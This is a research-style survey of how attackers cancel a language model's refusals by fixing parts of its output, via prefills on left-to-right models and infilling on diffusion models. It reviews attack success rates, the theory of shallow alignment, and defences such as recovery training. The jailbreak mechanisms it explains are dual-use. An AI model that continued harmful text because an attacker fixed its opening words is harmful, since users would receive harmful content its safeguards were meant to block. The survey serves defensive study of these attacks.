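# Refusal behaviour when attackers can fix parts of a language model's output

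## How refusals are trained and how a user can fix output tokens

A refusal is an answer in which a language model declines a harmful request. Developers train their models to refuse. In an ordinary conversation, the model writes its whole answer, but some interfaces and some kinds of model also let the user write part of it beforehand. The model must keep those words and fill in the rest, and a model that normally refuses may then produce the harmful text.

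### Left-to-right models and refusal training

A language model works on tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Most current models produce them from left to right (the technical term is autoregressive). For a text of L tokens, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, write the probability that such a model assigns as a product:

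$$p_\theta(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i})$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and x with the superscript "<i" stands for all the tokens before the i-th (none for the first). Each factor is the probability of one token given everything to its left. To generate text from this formula, the software samples a first token, adds it to the input, samples a second, and continues until the model produces a token that marks the end. An answer of n tokens takes n runs of the model. The model can't go back and change earlier tokens, and Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) point out in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* that an early mistake stays in the text and affects everything after it.

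Training on large text collections teaches a model to continue text, harmful text included. Refusals come from later training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect pairs of a prompt p and a good answer r, and where the prompt asks for something harmful, r is a refusal. They then adjust the weights to make r more probable, which for a left-to-right model means minimising

$$-\sum_{i} \log p_\theta(r^i \mid p, r^1,\dots,r^{i-1})$$

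The sum includes only the answer's tokens, and every term after the first conditions on earlier tokens of the same answer. If r is "I can't help with that", the model learns to predict "help" after "I can't".

Other methods work from comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge which of two answers is better, a second model learns to predict those judgments as a score, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of high-scoring answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) omits the scoring model and adjusts the weights directly from pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, such as a refusal and a compliant reply to the same harmful request. *A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers widely use both methods for safety. It also notes that simple refusal training tends to change only the first few output tokens,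 a weakness that researchers call shallow alignment.

### Masked diffusion

A diffusion language model starts with noise and turns it into text over several passes. The idea comes from image generators, where noise means small random changes to the pixels. Tokens can't be changed slightly, so most open diffusion language models use masking instead, which puts a special mask token wherever a token is missing.

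LLaDA, the model that Nie and colleagues built, is the standard example. One step of its supervised fine-tuning goes like this:

1. Draw a mask rate t at random, uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each token of the answer with a mask, independently, with probability t. The prompt stays intact.
3. Run the model once to predict all the masked tokens, from the prompt and from the answer tokens that survive on either side of each gap.
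4. Compare the predictions with the original tokens and adjust the weights to reduce the loss.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\in S} -\log p_\theta(r^i\mid p,\,\tilde r)\right]$$

where r is the original answer, r with a tilde the partly masked version, and S the set of masked positions. The E stands for an average over training pairs, mask rates and random choices of masks. Because the sum covers only the positions in S, surviving tokens contribute nothing. The factor 1/t evens out the mask rates. At t = 0.1 an answer of 100 tokens has about ten masks, at t = 0.9 about ninety, and dividing by t puts both sums on the scale of the full hundred. Pretraining uses the same loss with no prompt set apart, so that masks can fall anywhere in the text.

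This training largely resembles that of BERT, an older model that also learned by filling gaps, but BERT used a fixed mask rate. With a random rate, the loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text, so minimising it is a sound way to fit a generative model. The random rate also trains a single network on everything from an empty answer to an answer with one word missing.

Generation starts from the prompt and an answer of preset length made entirely of masks. In each denoising step, the model predicts every masked token, and the software keeps some of the predictions and masks the rest again. When the mask rate falls from t to s, the software re-masks a fraction s/t of the new predictions on average. With eight positions and four equal steps, the first step (from 1 to 0.75) predicts eight tokens and keeps two, the second predicts six and keeps two, and so on until no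 masks are left. Real settings keep more tokens per step. In *The Devil Behind the Mask*, Wen, Qu and colleagues (2025) ran their comparison attacks on diffusion models with 512-token answers and 32 steps, or 16 tokens per step on average. The model predicts the tokens in a step independently of one another, so they can clash. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example "she sell", where either "she sells" or "they sell" would have been fine.

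The decoding software determines which predictions to keep, and this sets the order in which the answer appears. Nie and colleagues describe keeping a random subset, keeping the predictions with the highest confidence, and dividing the answer into blocks that are completed from left to right. Jeung and colleagues add strict left-to-right and right-to-left orders, and a rule that picks the positions with the lowest entropy, where the model's probability is most concentrated on a few tokens. All of these methods work with the same weights, so a diffusion model has no built-in position that it must fill first, and the opening of a refusal may appear early or late depending on the decoding setting.

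In plain masked diffusion, a token stays fixed once the sampler has kept it, because training never includes an example of revising an unmasked token. Newer samplers can mask some finished tokens again. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, uses no masks. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) explains that the model starts from a block of 256 random vocabulary tokens, any of which can change at any step. Kuleshov and colleagues call this design uniform-state diffusion. Anyone who wanted to fix words in such a model would have to make the sampler hold them in place, or the model could overwrite them.

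Refusal training also works for diffusion models, but reinforcement learning is harder to apply because it usually needs the probability of a sampled answer. A left-to-right model gets this by multiplying the probabilities of each token given the ones before it. For a diffusion model the exact calculation is intractable, so developers use approximations. The original LLaDA had supervised fine-tuning on 4.5 million pairs and no reinforcement learning. Its successor, LLaDA-1.5, added a preference method, VRPO, which reduces the random error in the training signal. It is unclear how much of this material taught refusals. The domains that Nie and colleagues name are code, mathematics, instruction-following and structured data, and Jeung and colleagues report that the alignment pipelines of LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream, another open diffusion model, are not public. Wen and colleagues inferred that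 such models had received some safety training from the fact that they resisted older attacks about as well as left-to-right models did.

### Filling gaps between fixed words

Take the sentence "Bake the ___ for ___ minutes, until the crust is brown." At the first blank, a left-to-right model can use only "Bake the", so "cookies", "fish" and "potatoes" are all reasonable. A masked diffusion model takes the whole line as input, with masks in the blanks, and the word "crust" makes "loaf" or "pie" much more likely. Suppose the first denoising step predicts "loaf" with high confidence and "20" with low confidence. The software keeps "loaf" and masks the number again. In the second step, the input includes "loaf", and "40" may become more likely than "20".

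Fixing output tokens requires no change to the model. The software runs the usual steps but starts from a partly masked answer instead of a fully masked one. The model must keep the words around the blanks, called fixed tokens, and fill the blanks, called free positions. The user decides how many tokens each blank holds. The network receives a fixed word in the same form as a word it produced in an earlier step, because the input doesn't record where an unmasked token came from.

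Infilling, which means generating missing text from the text on both sides, is one reason people want diffusion models. Wen and colleagues give as examples rewriting a single unsatisfactory passage, filling the slots of a JSON template, and filling in a form with facts from a document. *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026) recommends Google's model for in-line editing and code infilling.

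A user can fix tokens in four kinds of place. With a short answer about mending a puncture, they look like this:

| Place of the fixed tokens | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Start (a prefill) | First take the wheel off the bicycle, ______ |
| Middle | ______ lever the tyre over the rim ______ |
| End | ______ and pump the tyre up again. |
| Scattered | First ______, then ______ the tube, and finally ______. |

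A prefill is easy for a left-to-right model to handle, since the software only has to add the fixed words to the input and let the model continue. The other three are harder. The product formula implies a probability for the third token given the tenth, but computing it would require summing over every possible way to fill the gap between them. Some left-to-right models avoid this with fill-in-the-middle training, which moves the later text in front of the gap.

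For LLaDA and similar models, all four rows of the table are the same task with the masks in different places. Models that generate in blocks fall between these models and left-to-right ones. DiffusionGemma finishes one block of 256 tokens before it begins the next, and only positions within the same block can condition on each other in both directions. An ending fixed in a later block therefore can't influence an earlier block.

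### The models under test

Six diffusion models come up repeatedly in this research:

- LLaDA (8 billion parameters, 2025) has public weights. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA2.0*, scaled the line up to 100 billion parameters, and *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) introduced a stronger 8-billion-parameter version, iLLaDA.
- Dream (7 billion, 2025) also has public weights. Its developers started from Qwen2.5, a left-to-right model, and it was still a standard point of comparison in the iLLaDA work of June 2026.
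- MMaDA (8 billion, 2025) is an open model that handles images as well as text. Wen and colleagues tested a variant with extra training on step-by-step reasoning.
- Gemini Diffusion was a Google experiment. Willison (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, recalls a brief release in May 2025 with no further announcements until the research came back as DiffusionGemma.
- Mercury 2 is a commercial model that Inception launched in February 2026 and sells through an API. It is no longer the company's flagship: Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* announced Mercury 3 on October 19, 2026.
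- DiffusionGemma (25.2 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active at a time) came out with public weights on June 10, 2026. Google built it from its left-to-right model Gemma 4 and labels it experimental.

Wen and colleagues worked with the first three families and some open code models. With public weights, a user controls the whole input, including the masks, without going through a provider's software. This makes the models convenient to attack, but they are small and date from 2025. Inception says Mercury 3 is more than 40 times the size of Mercury 1, and a result on an 8-billion-parameter research model may not hold for a product that large.

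### How researchers score an attack

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that yield a harmful answer. It depends on which requests the researchers use and on who or what judges the answers. Three benchmarks supply most of the requests. HarmBench is a general framework for comparing attacks and defences. JailbreakBench has fixed scoring rules and 100 behaviours that violate usage policies. StrongREJECT has requests for specific harmful information and its own automated scorer. The scorer addresses a known problem with jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to answer where it would normally refuse. Many supposedly successful jailbreaks make the model less capable, so that it stops refusing but gives a useless answer.

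Wen and colleagues judged answers in four ways. The crudest method searches the answer for stock phrases of refusal, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. A trained classifier does better because it uses both the request and the answer to judge whether the answer is harmful. For HarmBench this was a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters; for JailbreakBench they followed the benchmark's guidelines and used the general-purpose Llama 3 70B. The harm score comes from GPT-4o, which rates each answer from 1 (a refusal, or something harmless or irrelevant) to 5 (fully does what the harmful request asked). For the StrongREJECT score, a model fine-tuned for the purpose also rates each answer from 1 to 5, and the rating is then rescaled to between 0 and 1, or 0 and 100 in their tables.

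They checked only the GPT-4o score against human ratings. Two evaluators rated 100 answers, and with a cut-off at 3, their harmful-or-safe judgements matched GPT-4o's in 94% and 93% of cases. This is good agreement, but all 100 answers came from a single attack, and the cut-off was looser than the score of 5 the researchers require for a successful jailbreak.

The judges can disagree greatly. The table shows figures from Wen and colleagues for one attack, ReNeLLM, which rewrites the harmful request and embeds it in an invented scenario. The attack works through the prompt alone and fixes no output tokens.

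| Model and benchmark | Success by keywords | Success by classifier or evaluator | Harm score (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA, HarmBench | 98.0% | 34.2% | 4.5 |
| LLaDA, JailbreakBench | 96.0% | 80.0% | 4.8 |
| Dream, HarmBench | 83.9% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Dream, JailbreakBench | 82.7% | 11.5% | 2.5 |

On HarmBench, LLaDA almost never used a refusal phrase, but only about a third of its answers counted as harmful. An evasive or off-topic answer contains no apology, so the keyword test does not count it as a refusal. The two benchmarks use different requests and different evaluators, so part of the jump from 34.2% to 80.0% may come from the change of judge.

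Keyword tests can also undercount successes. When Wen and colleagues gave MMaDA the JailbreakBench requests with no attack, the keyword test counted 25.0% successes and the evaluator 33.0%. Their list of refusal phrases includes the bare words "illegal" and "unethical", so the test counts an answer as a refusal even if it warns the reader and then complies.

Even the ranking of attacks can change with the measure used. Wen and colleagues built an attack that fixes scattered text in the answer. Against LLaDA on HarmBench, its basic version scored slightly below ReNeLLM on the keyword measure and the GPT-4o harm score, but well above it on the classifier measure.

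## Why fixed tokens can cancel a refusal

Suppose a model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 when a user makes a certain harmful request. That figure describes answers the model wrote from an empty start. Once a user fixes some tokens F, the model fills the free positions from a different distribution:

$$p(\text{free}\mid \text{request}, F)$$

Compliant answers can dominate this distribution even if they are very rare overall.

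### The probability argument

Take a harmless stand-in. Developers have trained a model to refuse all questions about bicycle repair. A user asks how to mend a puncture and fixes the words "First take the wheel off the bicycle" at the start of the answer. To keep things simple, assume that every answer is either compliant (C) or a refusal (R). Bayes' rule then gives the chance of compliance once F is in place:

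$$p(C\mid F)=\frac{p(C)\,p(F\mid C)}{p(C)\,p(F\mid C)+p(R)\,p(F\mid R)}$$

Now some invented numbers. The model complies once in 1,000 tries, one compliant answer in 100 starts with F, and one refusal in ten million does:

$$\frac{0.001\times 0.01}{0.001\times 0.01+0.999\times 0.0000001}\approx 0.99$$

So a model that refuses 99.9% of the time when no output is fixed complies about 99% of the time after F. The size of the jump depends on how much more likely F is in a compliant answer than in a refusal. In this example, it is 100,000 times more likely.

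| Chance of complying without F | How many times likelier F is in a compliant answer | Chance of complying with F |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 99% |

Fixing only the word "bicycle" would do little, because a refusal may well mention bicycles too. More refusal training of the usual kind lowers the starting chance of compliance, which helps against a given F (the fourth row). But the user can fix more words, and if each extra word is ten times more likely in a compliant answer than in a refusal, three of them cancel a thousandfold reduction in that chance.

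For a prefill on a left-to-right model, this calculation is exact. The prefill fixes the tokens for the first factors in the model's product formula, and the software samples the later tokens from the remaining factors. The calculation doesn't determine p(F | R), the share of refusals that start with F before declining, and training can change it.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, give an extreme case with just two factors. Let x be the request, h a harmful answer and h₁ its first token. The model could have

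$$p(h\mid x)=p(h_1\mid x)\times p(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)=0\times 1=0$$

This model never writes h by itself. If a user fixes h₁, the zero probability of h₁ drops out of the product, and the rest of h follows with certainty. Bayes' rule can't give the probability of the second token after h₁, because that would mean dividing zero by zero. The network still predicts a second token, and its prediction depends on how training affected its behaviour, if at all, in a state it never reaches without intervention.

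### What refusal training covers

Refusal training rarely includes responses that already begin with harmful text. In supervised fine-tuning, people write the example answers, and Qi and colleagues point out that nobody naturally writes a refusal that begins with half of the harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded or penalised for answers it writes itself. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalised for continuing one. Qi and colleagues mention in a footnote that this resembles the exploration problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent can't learn about situations it doesn't visit, but they leave the link to later work.

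The openings are very uniform. On HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. A short opening like this also greatly reduces harmful answers from a model with no safety training. The base version of Llama 2, which was only pretrained, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, as judged by GPT-4. When the researchers fixed "I apologize, but I cannot" at the start, the share fell to 2.1%. This is the bicycle calculation in reverse, because the fixed tokens are far more likely in a refusal. Safety training can therefore get good results by changing only the first few predictions, since the model has already learned from pretraining how a refusal continues.

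Preference training is a partial exception, because the rejected answer in a DPO pair may be harmful from start to finish, so the loss includes predictions made partway through harmful text. But the loss lowers the probability of the rejected answer as a whole, and making the first token very unlikely is enough to do that, even if the probabilities of the later tokens don't change. The pair also contains no example of returning to a refusal from the middle of a harmful answer.

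To see where training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues compared the aligned and base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma at each token of harmful answers to the HEx-PHI instructions. They used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero where two models give the same next-token probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, so in the middle of a harmful answer the aligned model predicts much the same next token as a model with no safety training.

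Diffusion training covers more states, but it also leaves out those where the visible words come from a compliant answer and the target is a refusal. Suppose the refusal is "I can't help with bicycle repairs". Random masking may turn it into "I can't ___ with ___ repairs", and over many draws the model learns to complete the refusal from almost any part of it. But every visible word in these examples comes from a refusal. A line like "First ___ the wheel, then ___ the tube" never appears with a refusal as the target. Pretraining did include lines like it, with ordinary repair words as the correct answers, so the model has learned to fill those blanks with repair words, and refusal training doesn't teach it otherwise.

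Jeung and colleagues ran the KL comparison on LLaDA, using 150 harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset and harmful answers from the base model. They revealed each answer token by token in left-to-right, confidence-based and random order. In all three orders, the aligned and base models differed strongly in the earliest steps, and the difference faded quickly. In random order the first tokens can fall anywhere in the text, so the fading seems to depend on how much of the harmful answer is already visible, not on position. Some of the fading may occur because the surrounding words almost determine the last few blanks, so any two competent models will make similar predictions. Their proposed method fills the gap in coverage by masking harmful answers during safety training as well.

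### Formal results on alignment depth

Several researchers have tried to prove that ordinary training must produce shallow alignment. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analyses reinforcement learning that lowers the expected harm of an answer while a penalty keeps the model close to the base model. Let yₜ be the token at position t and hₜ the expected harm of the finished answer given its first t tokens. The gradient of expected harm, which determines how training adjusts the weights, is then

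$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}]=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The covariance measures how the expected harm depends on the choice of token at position t. If all the candidate tokens lead to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and the position contributes nothing. Young calls the smallest number of opening tokens that determine how harmful the answer will be the harm horizon. If answers that open with "I can't" always end as refusals and answers that open with "First" always comply, the horizon comes within the first word or two, and the harm term gives no training signal for later tokens, no matter how much data is used or how long training runs.

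The exploration problem also appears in the formula, because the outer average is taken over openings that the model itself produces. An opening that appears once in 100,000 answers therefore has almost no weight, even if the next token could still make a difference.

The proof considers one prompt at a time and treats harm as a fixed, known score, but real reward models are learned from limited data and can be wrong on unusual text. The gradient at later positions is exactly zero only if the opening settles the harm completely. If later tokens can still change the outcome a little, the gradient there is small but not zero. Young also derives how far the trained model ends up from the base model at each position, assuming a weak preference against harm and separate parameters for each position. Transformers use the same weights at every position. Young accounts for this in an appendix and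 finds that later positions do change, but the changes have no correlation with harm. A high KL divergence deep in an answer is therefore poor evidence of deep alignment by itself, and Young recommends also measuring how likely the model is to start refusing after a harmful opening.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, with a different argument, in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They assume that after some critical position the base model is nearly certain of each next token, whether the answer is a refusal or harmful. If the model already predicts a token with probability 0.99, the gradient from that token is small because there is little to correct. They prove that, if derivatives are bounded and training steps are small enough, these gradients stay small throughout training and the predictions after the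 critical position stay close to the base model's.

The assumption of near-certainty is the weak point in this explanation. Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probabilities rose sharply after the first positions but levelled off around 0.5, which the researchers call a "soft" version of their assumption. At a probability of 0.5, the gradient of the supervised loss with respect to the correct token's score is still half its maximum size. This is consistent with weaker learning at late positions, but not with an absence of learning.

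*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives another explanation for the concentration of gradients. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive gradient from many terms of the loss, while the signal for late tokens weakens as it passes through a long context. This happens in all left-to-right training, yet models still learn to write good late tokens in ordinary text. It may add to the effect, but I would not expect it to explain shallow refusals on its own.

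Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, ask how deep alignment should go. They describe a language model as a Markov chain, a system that jumps between states with fixed probabilities, and assume that fine-tuning repeatedly adjusts the table of those probabilities. Their theorem says that with enough training steps and a high enough learning rate, the chance of leaving a refusal state becomes as small as one likes. In their simplest example there are two states:

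| From | To refusal, before | To non-refusal, before | To refusal, after | To non-refusal, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | 0.7 | 0.3 | about 1 | about 0 |
| Non-refusal | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The bottom row doesn't change. Fixed tokens can put the model in that row from the start. The theorem guarantees that a refusal lasts, but it doesn't guarantee that a model in the bottom row will recover.

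These results don't imply that the first few words are special in themselves. In the training design described in *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses the request before committing to a decision. The aligned and unaligned models diverge throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision token, and then converge. Overwriting the decision still made the reply safer or less safe, depending on the direction of the change, although training had also made the text after it more robust. This agrees with Young's account, in which the training signal concentrates at whichever tokens determine the outcome.

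### What recovery would cost

The proofs concern ordinary training objectives, so they don't show that a model is unable to refuse after F. The bicycle example suggests that training a model to do so could have very little effect on its ordinary answers. About one in 100,000 of the model's answers to the request starts with F. If training turned all of these into refusals, p(C | F) would fall from 99% to zero, but a user who fixes no tokens would see a difference in only about one answer in 100,000. A left-to-right model allows this because each of its predictions can in principle take any value, whatever the others are.

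In practice the predictions share weights, so changing them in a rare state can also affect them in common ones. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on safety recovery examples, in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows. They used 256 sets of a request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time the refusal came at once, and otherwise it came after 1 to 100 harmful tokens. To preserve the model's ordinary behaviour, they mixed in harmless instructions paired with its own earlier answers. The divergence from the base model rose at later positions, as intended. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The drop is small, but the result covers only one 7-billion-parameter model and one measure of usefulness.

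Young gives a formula for a related objective, which adds a penalty whenever the model fails to start a refusal after a harmful opening. Beyond the harm horizon, if p₀ is the base model's chance of starting a refusal at some position and β the strength of the penalty there, the best solution has

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+\beta$$

With β = 7, a base chance of 0.1% rises to about 52%, but a base chance of one in a million rises to only 0.1%. The penalty therefore has to be larger deep inside a harmful answer, where the base model may give a refusal almost no probability. Young expects a trade-off with fluency or knowledge, and notes that a transformer of finite size may be unable to recover from every possible harmful opening.

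### Diffusion models and conflicting predictions

For a diffusion model, the Bayes calculation is only a guide, because it assumes that all the model's predictions come from one joint distribution over whole answers, and masked models don't guarantee this. *CONTESTS* (2024) gives an example with two words, each either "yes" or "no". If the model fills the second word first, it might give that word a 0.9 chance of being "yes", and the first word a 0.9 chance once the second is "yes", so it produces "yes yes" with probability 0.81. If the same model fills the first word first, it might give that word a 0.1 chance of being "yes", and the second word a 0.1 chance once the first is "yes", so it produces "yes yes" with probability 0.01.

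*Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (Young, Chen and You, 2023) uses a counting argument to explain why a masked model's predictions can contradict one another. With a vocabulary of V tokens and answers of length L, a joint distribution is defined by V^L − 1 independent numbers. A left-to-right model supplies exactly that many, so its predictions can't contradict one another. A masked model supplies L × (V^L − V^(L−1)) from the cases with a single blank alone. For two yes-or-no words, that is four numbers when only three are needed, and the excess is vastly larger for real text. Such contradictions occur in trained models. When Young and colleagues changed the masking pattern around the same multiple-choice question, two predictions from UL2-20B, an older masked model, disagreed on the answer 14% of the time on average.

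Kim (2026), in *Path-Dependent Denoising*, turns the example into a test for diffusion models. The test fills two blanks in both orders and takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. A consistent model scores zero, and the "yes yes" case above scores about 4.4 in absolute value. Kim proves that the score is zero everywhere if the network matches the training data perfectly for every set of visible tokens. Real networks fall short for reasons that include limited capacity and masking contexts that training didn't cover. Refusal training doesn't cover partly harmful answers, so there is little reason to expect the model's predictions in that context to agree with its low rate of compliance from an empty start.

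That rate also depends on the rule that selects which positions to unmask, because the same trained network gives a different distribution for each rule (*DUEL*, 2026). *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the unmasking order would make no difference if the predictions were perfect and the software filled one position at a time. With imperfect predictions, errors build up differently along each order. Filling several positions at once adds clashes like "she sell", even with a perfect network.

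The true chance of compliance after F could therefore be above or below the 99% in the example, and a refusal rate measured from fully masked answers does not limit it. Because only the shared weights connect the network's predictions in these two settings, developers can train what it predicts inside a partly harmful answer without having to match what it predicts from a fully masked one.

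## Fixing the first tokens of a left-to-right model's answer

Anyone who runs a left-to-right model on their own computer can prefill its answer, and some hosted services also allow this. Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic offered the option to developers who wanted more control over Claude's answers.

### How far a prefill raises compliance

Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo answer all 330 HEx-PHI instructions. They then fixed the first tokens of each harmful answer as the start of Llama-2-7B-Chat's reply, let the model continue, and had GPT-4 judge the result. With no fixed tokens, hardly any replies were harmful. The attack success rate was 42.1% with five fixed tokens and 57.0% with 40.

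Five prefilled tokens, only a few words, account for most of the rise. This fits the divergence measurements in the same work, where the aligned and base models differed mainly at the first few tokens. The 57.0% is also not far below the base model's 68.6% with no prefill. The short fixed refusal that made the base version of Llama 2 mostly harmless also worked on the base version of Google's Gemma 7B, cutting the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%.

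### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues repeated the prefill test after the recovery training described earlier. In the bicycle example, one of the training texts might read "First take the wheel off the I can't help with bicycle repairs." If x is the harmful request, h the harmful answer, k the number of its tokens that remain and r the refusal, the full objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

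where x′ is a harmless instruction and y′ the model's own earlier answer to it. The weight α was 0.2. The harmful tokens appear only to the right of the bar, as context, so the loss never rewards the model for writing them.

The results on HEx-PHI, again with GPT-4 as the judge, were:

| Fixed harmful tokens | Attack success before | Attack success after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
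| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Training also lowered the model's AlpacaEval score by about two points, as described earlier. The longest of these prefills is well within the 100 tokens that training covered, so the table doesn't show whether the model learned a general habit of stopping.

Recovery training also helped against attacks that fix no output tokens, but less. On HEx-PHI, it cut the success rate of GCG, which searches for a string of characters to append to the request, from 36.5% to 18.4%. The success rate of an attack that tries many sampling settings fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. In the original model, six training steps on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. The recovery-trained model was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples, although its rates of harmful answers were lower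 in several cases.

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested much longer prefills. They fine-tuned a GPT model until it complied with every request in four benchmarks, producing harmful answers that averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They used up to 2,500 tokens of these answers as prefills, and counted a refusal if a stock phrase such as "I cannot" appeared in the next 50 tokens. After 500 fixed tokens, Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of the requests in any benchmark. A recovery-trained version refused between 47.0% and 61.3%, at five times the depth it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as an arms race, because an attacker can always fix more tokens than training covered.

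They also found that ordinary fine-tuning can undo recovery training. Fifty training steps on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions, cut refusals after a 100-token prefill from 90% to 10%. Developers often fine-tune released models on such data, so this could happen without bad intent. Recovery training also did not help Gemma against AutoDAN, an attack that rewrites the prompt. Gemma failed to refuse 94% of 50 requests from the AdvBench benchmark after the training, compared with 92% before.

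Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, made the training conditions harsher. They started from an earlier finding about hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes for each token at each layer. The average hidden state for harmful prompts differs from the average for harmless ones along a "refusal direction", and removing that direction stops many refusals. If v is a hidden state and d̂ the direction scaled to length one, the removal is

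$$v' = v-\hat d\,\hat d^{\top}v$$

During training, the software applied this at randomly chosen layers and tokens, so the model had to learn to refuse even when part of its usual mechanism was missing. In some examples, it had to refuse after a harmful opening of 20 to 25 tokens. Xie and colleagues report about 95% fewer successful attacks across four model families and six types of attack. Their training prefixes were shorter than those of Qi and colleagues, so this figure shouldn't be taken as evidence about prefills of hundreds of tokens.

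### Recovery examples in the prompt

A provider can also put examples of recovery in the prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, added sample exchanges in which the answer starts to comply, then refuses after a word like "however". For comparison, they tried samples in which the answer refuses from the first word. The table gives attack success rates on AdvBench with six fixed tokens, as judged by a fine-tuned Mistral 7B model.

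| Model | No examples | Plain refusals | Recoveries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-13B | 91.3% | 86.0% | 4.0% |
| Falcon-7B | 86.7% | 28.3% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.9% | 22.3% | 1.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 95.4% | 93.3% | 63.1% |

Plain refusals mostly failed, probably because they demonstrate how to begin an answer, and the prefill has already fixed the beginning. The recoveries worked well on three of these models but much less well on SORRY-Bench, where attack success fell only from 64.4% to 49.1% for Vicuna-13B and from 42.0% to 37.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a second jailbreak in the prompt also weakened the defence. For Vicuna-7B on JailbreakBench, attack success rose from 10% with a prefill alone to between 72% and 78% with the combined attacks.

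The examples also caused over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Xue and colleagues found a serious increase in most of the models they tested, and larger models were no better. They suspect that a model can't learn from a few examples when to change direction halfway through an answer, because such answers are too rare in pretraining text, but they didn't test this. Recovery training can also increase over-refusal, as Zhang and colleagues report for Llama 2.

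### Where the harm signal survives

A prefill comes after the request. In a left-to-right model, the hidden state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so adding a prefill doesn't change what the network has already computed about the request. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) examines what that computation contains and why it doesn't produce a refusal.

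The main experiments used four small open models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Kwon trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a hidden state as input, to separate harmful AdvBench requests from harmless Alpaca instructions at the last token of the prompt, and it did so almost perfectly in all four models. Starting Qwen2.5-1.5B's answer with a short agreeable phrase cut refusals from 100% to 3%. Kwon detected refusals by their stock phrases, and a separate check of the content found that 94% of the non-refusals were coherent and harmful. The requests that the model now complied with had an average harm score of 0.975 on the probe, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests. The model therefore complied even though its hidden states at the end of the prompt contained a clear signal of harm.

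The prefill had a similar effect on two larger models, though more of their refusals remained. It cut refusals from 98% to 24% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium.

To find where the refusal fails, Kwon changed hidden states in a window covering the prefill and the next 18 tokens. Adding the harm direction to the first half of this window brought refusals back to 42%, about as many as adding it to the whole window (41%). Adding it to the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength. Random changes of the same size restored 14% on average in a similar run, so some of the effect is disruption. Kwon also took the average difference between the hidden states of refusing and complying answers and added it to the first half of the answer. This worked better, raising refusals on unseen requests from about zero to 74%, while a random change of the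 same size restored none.

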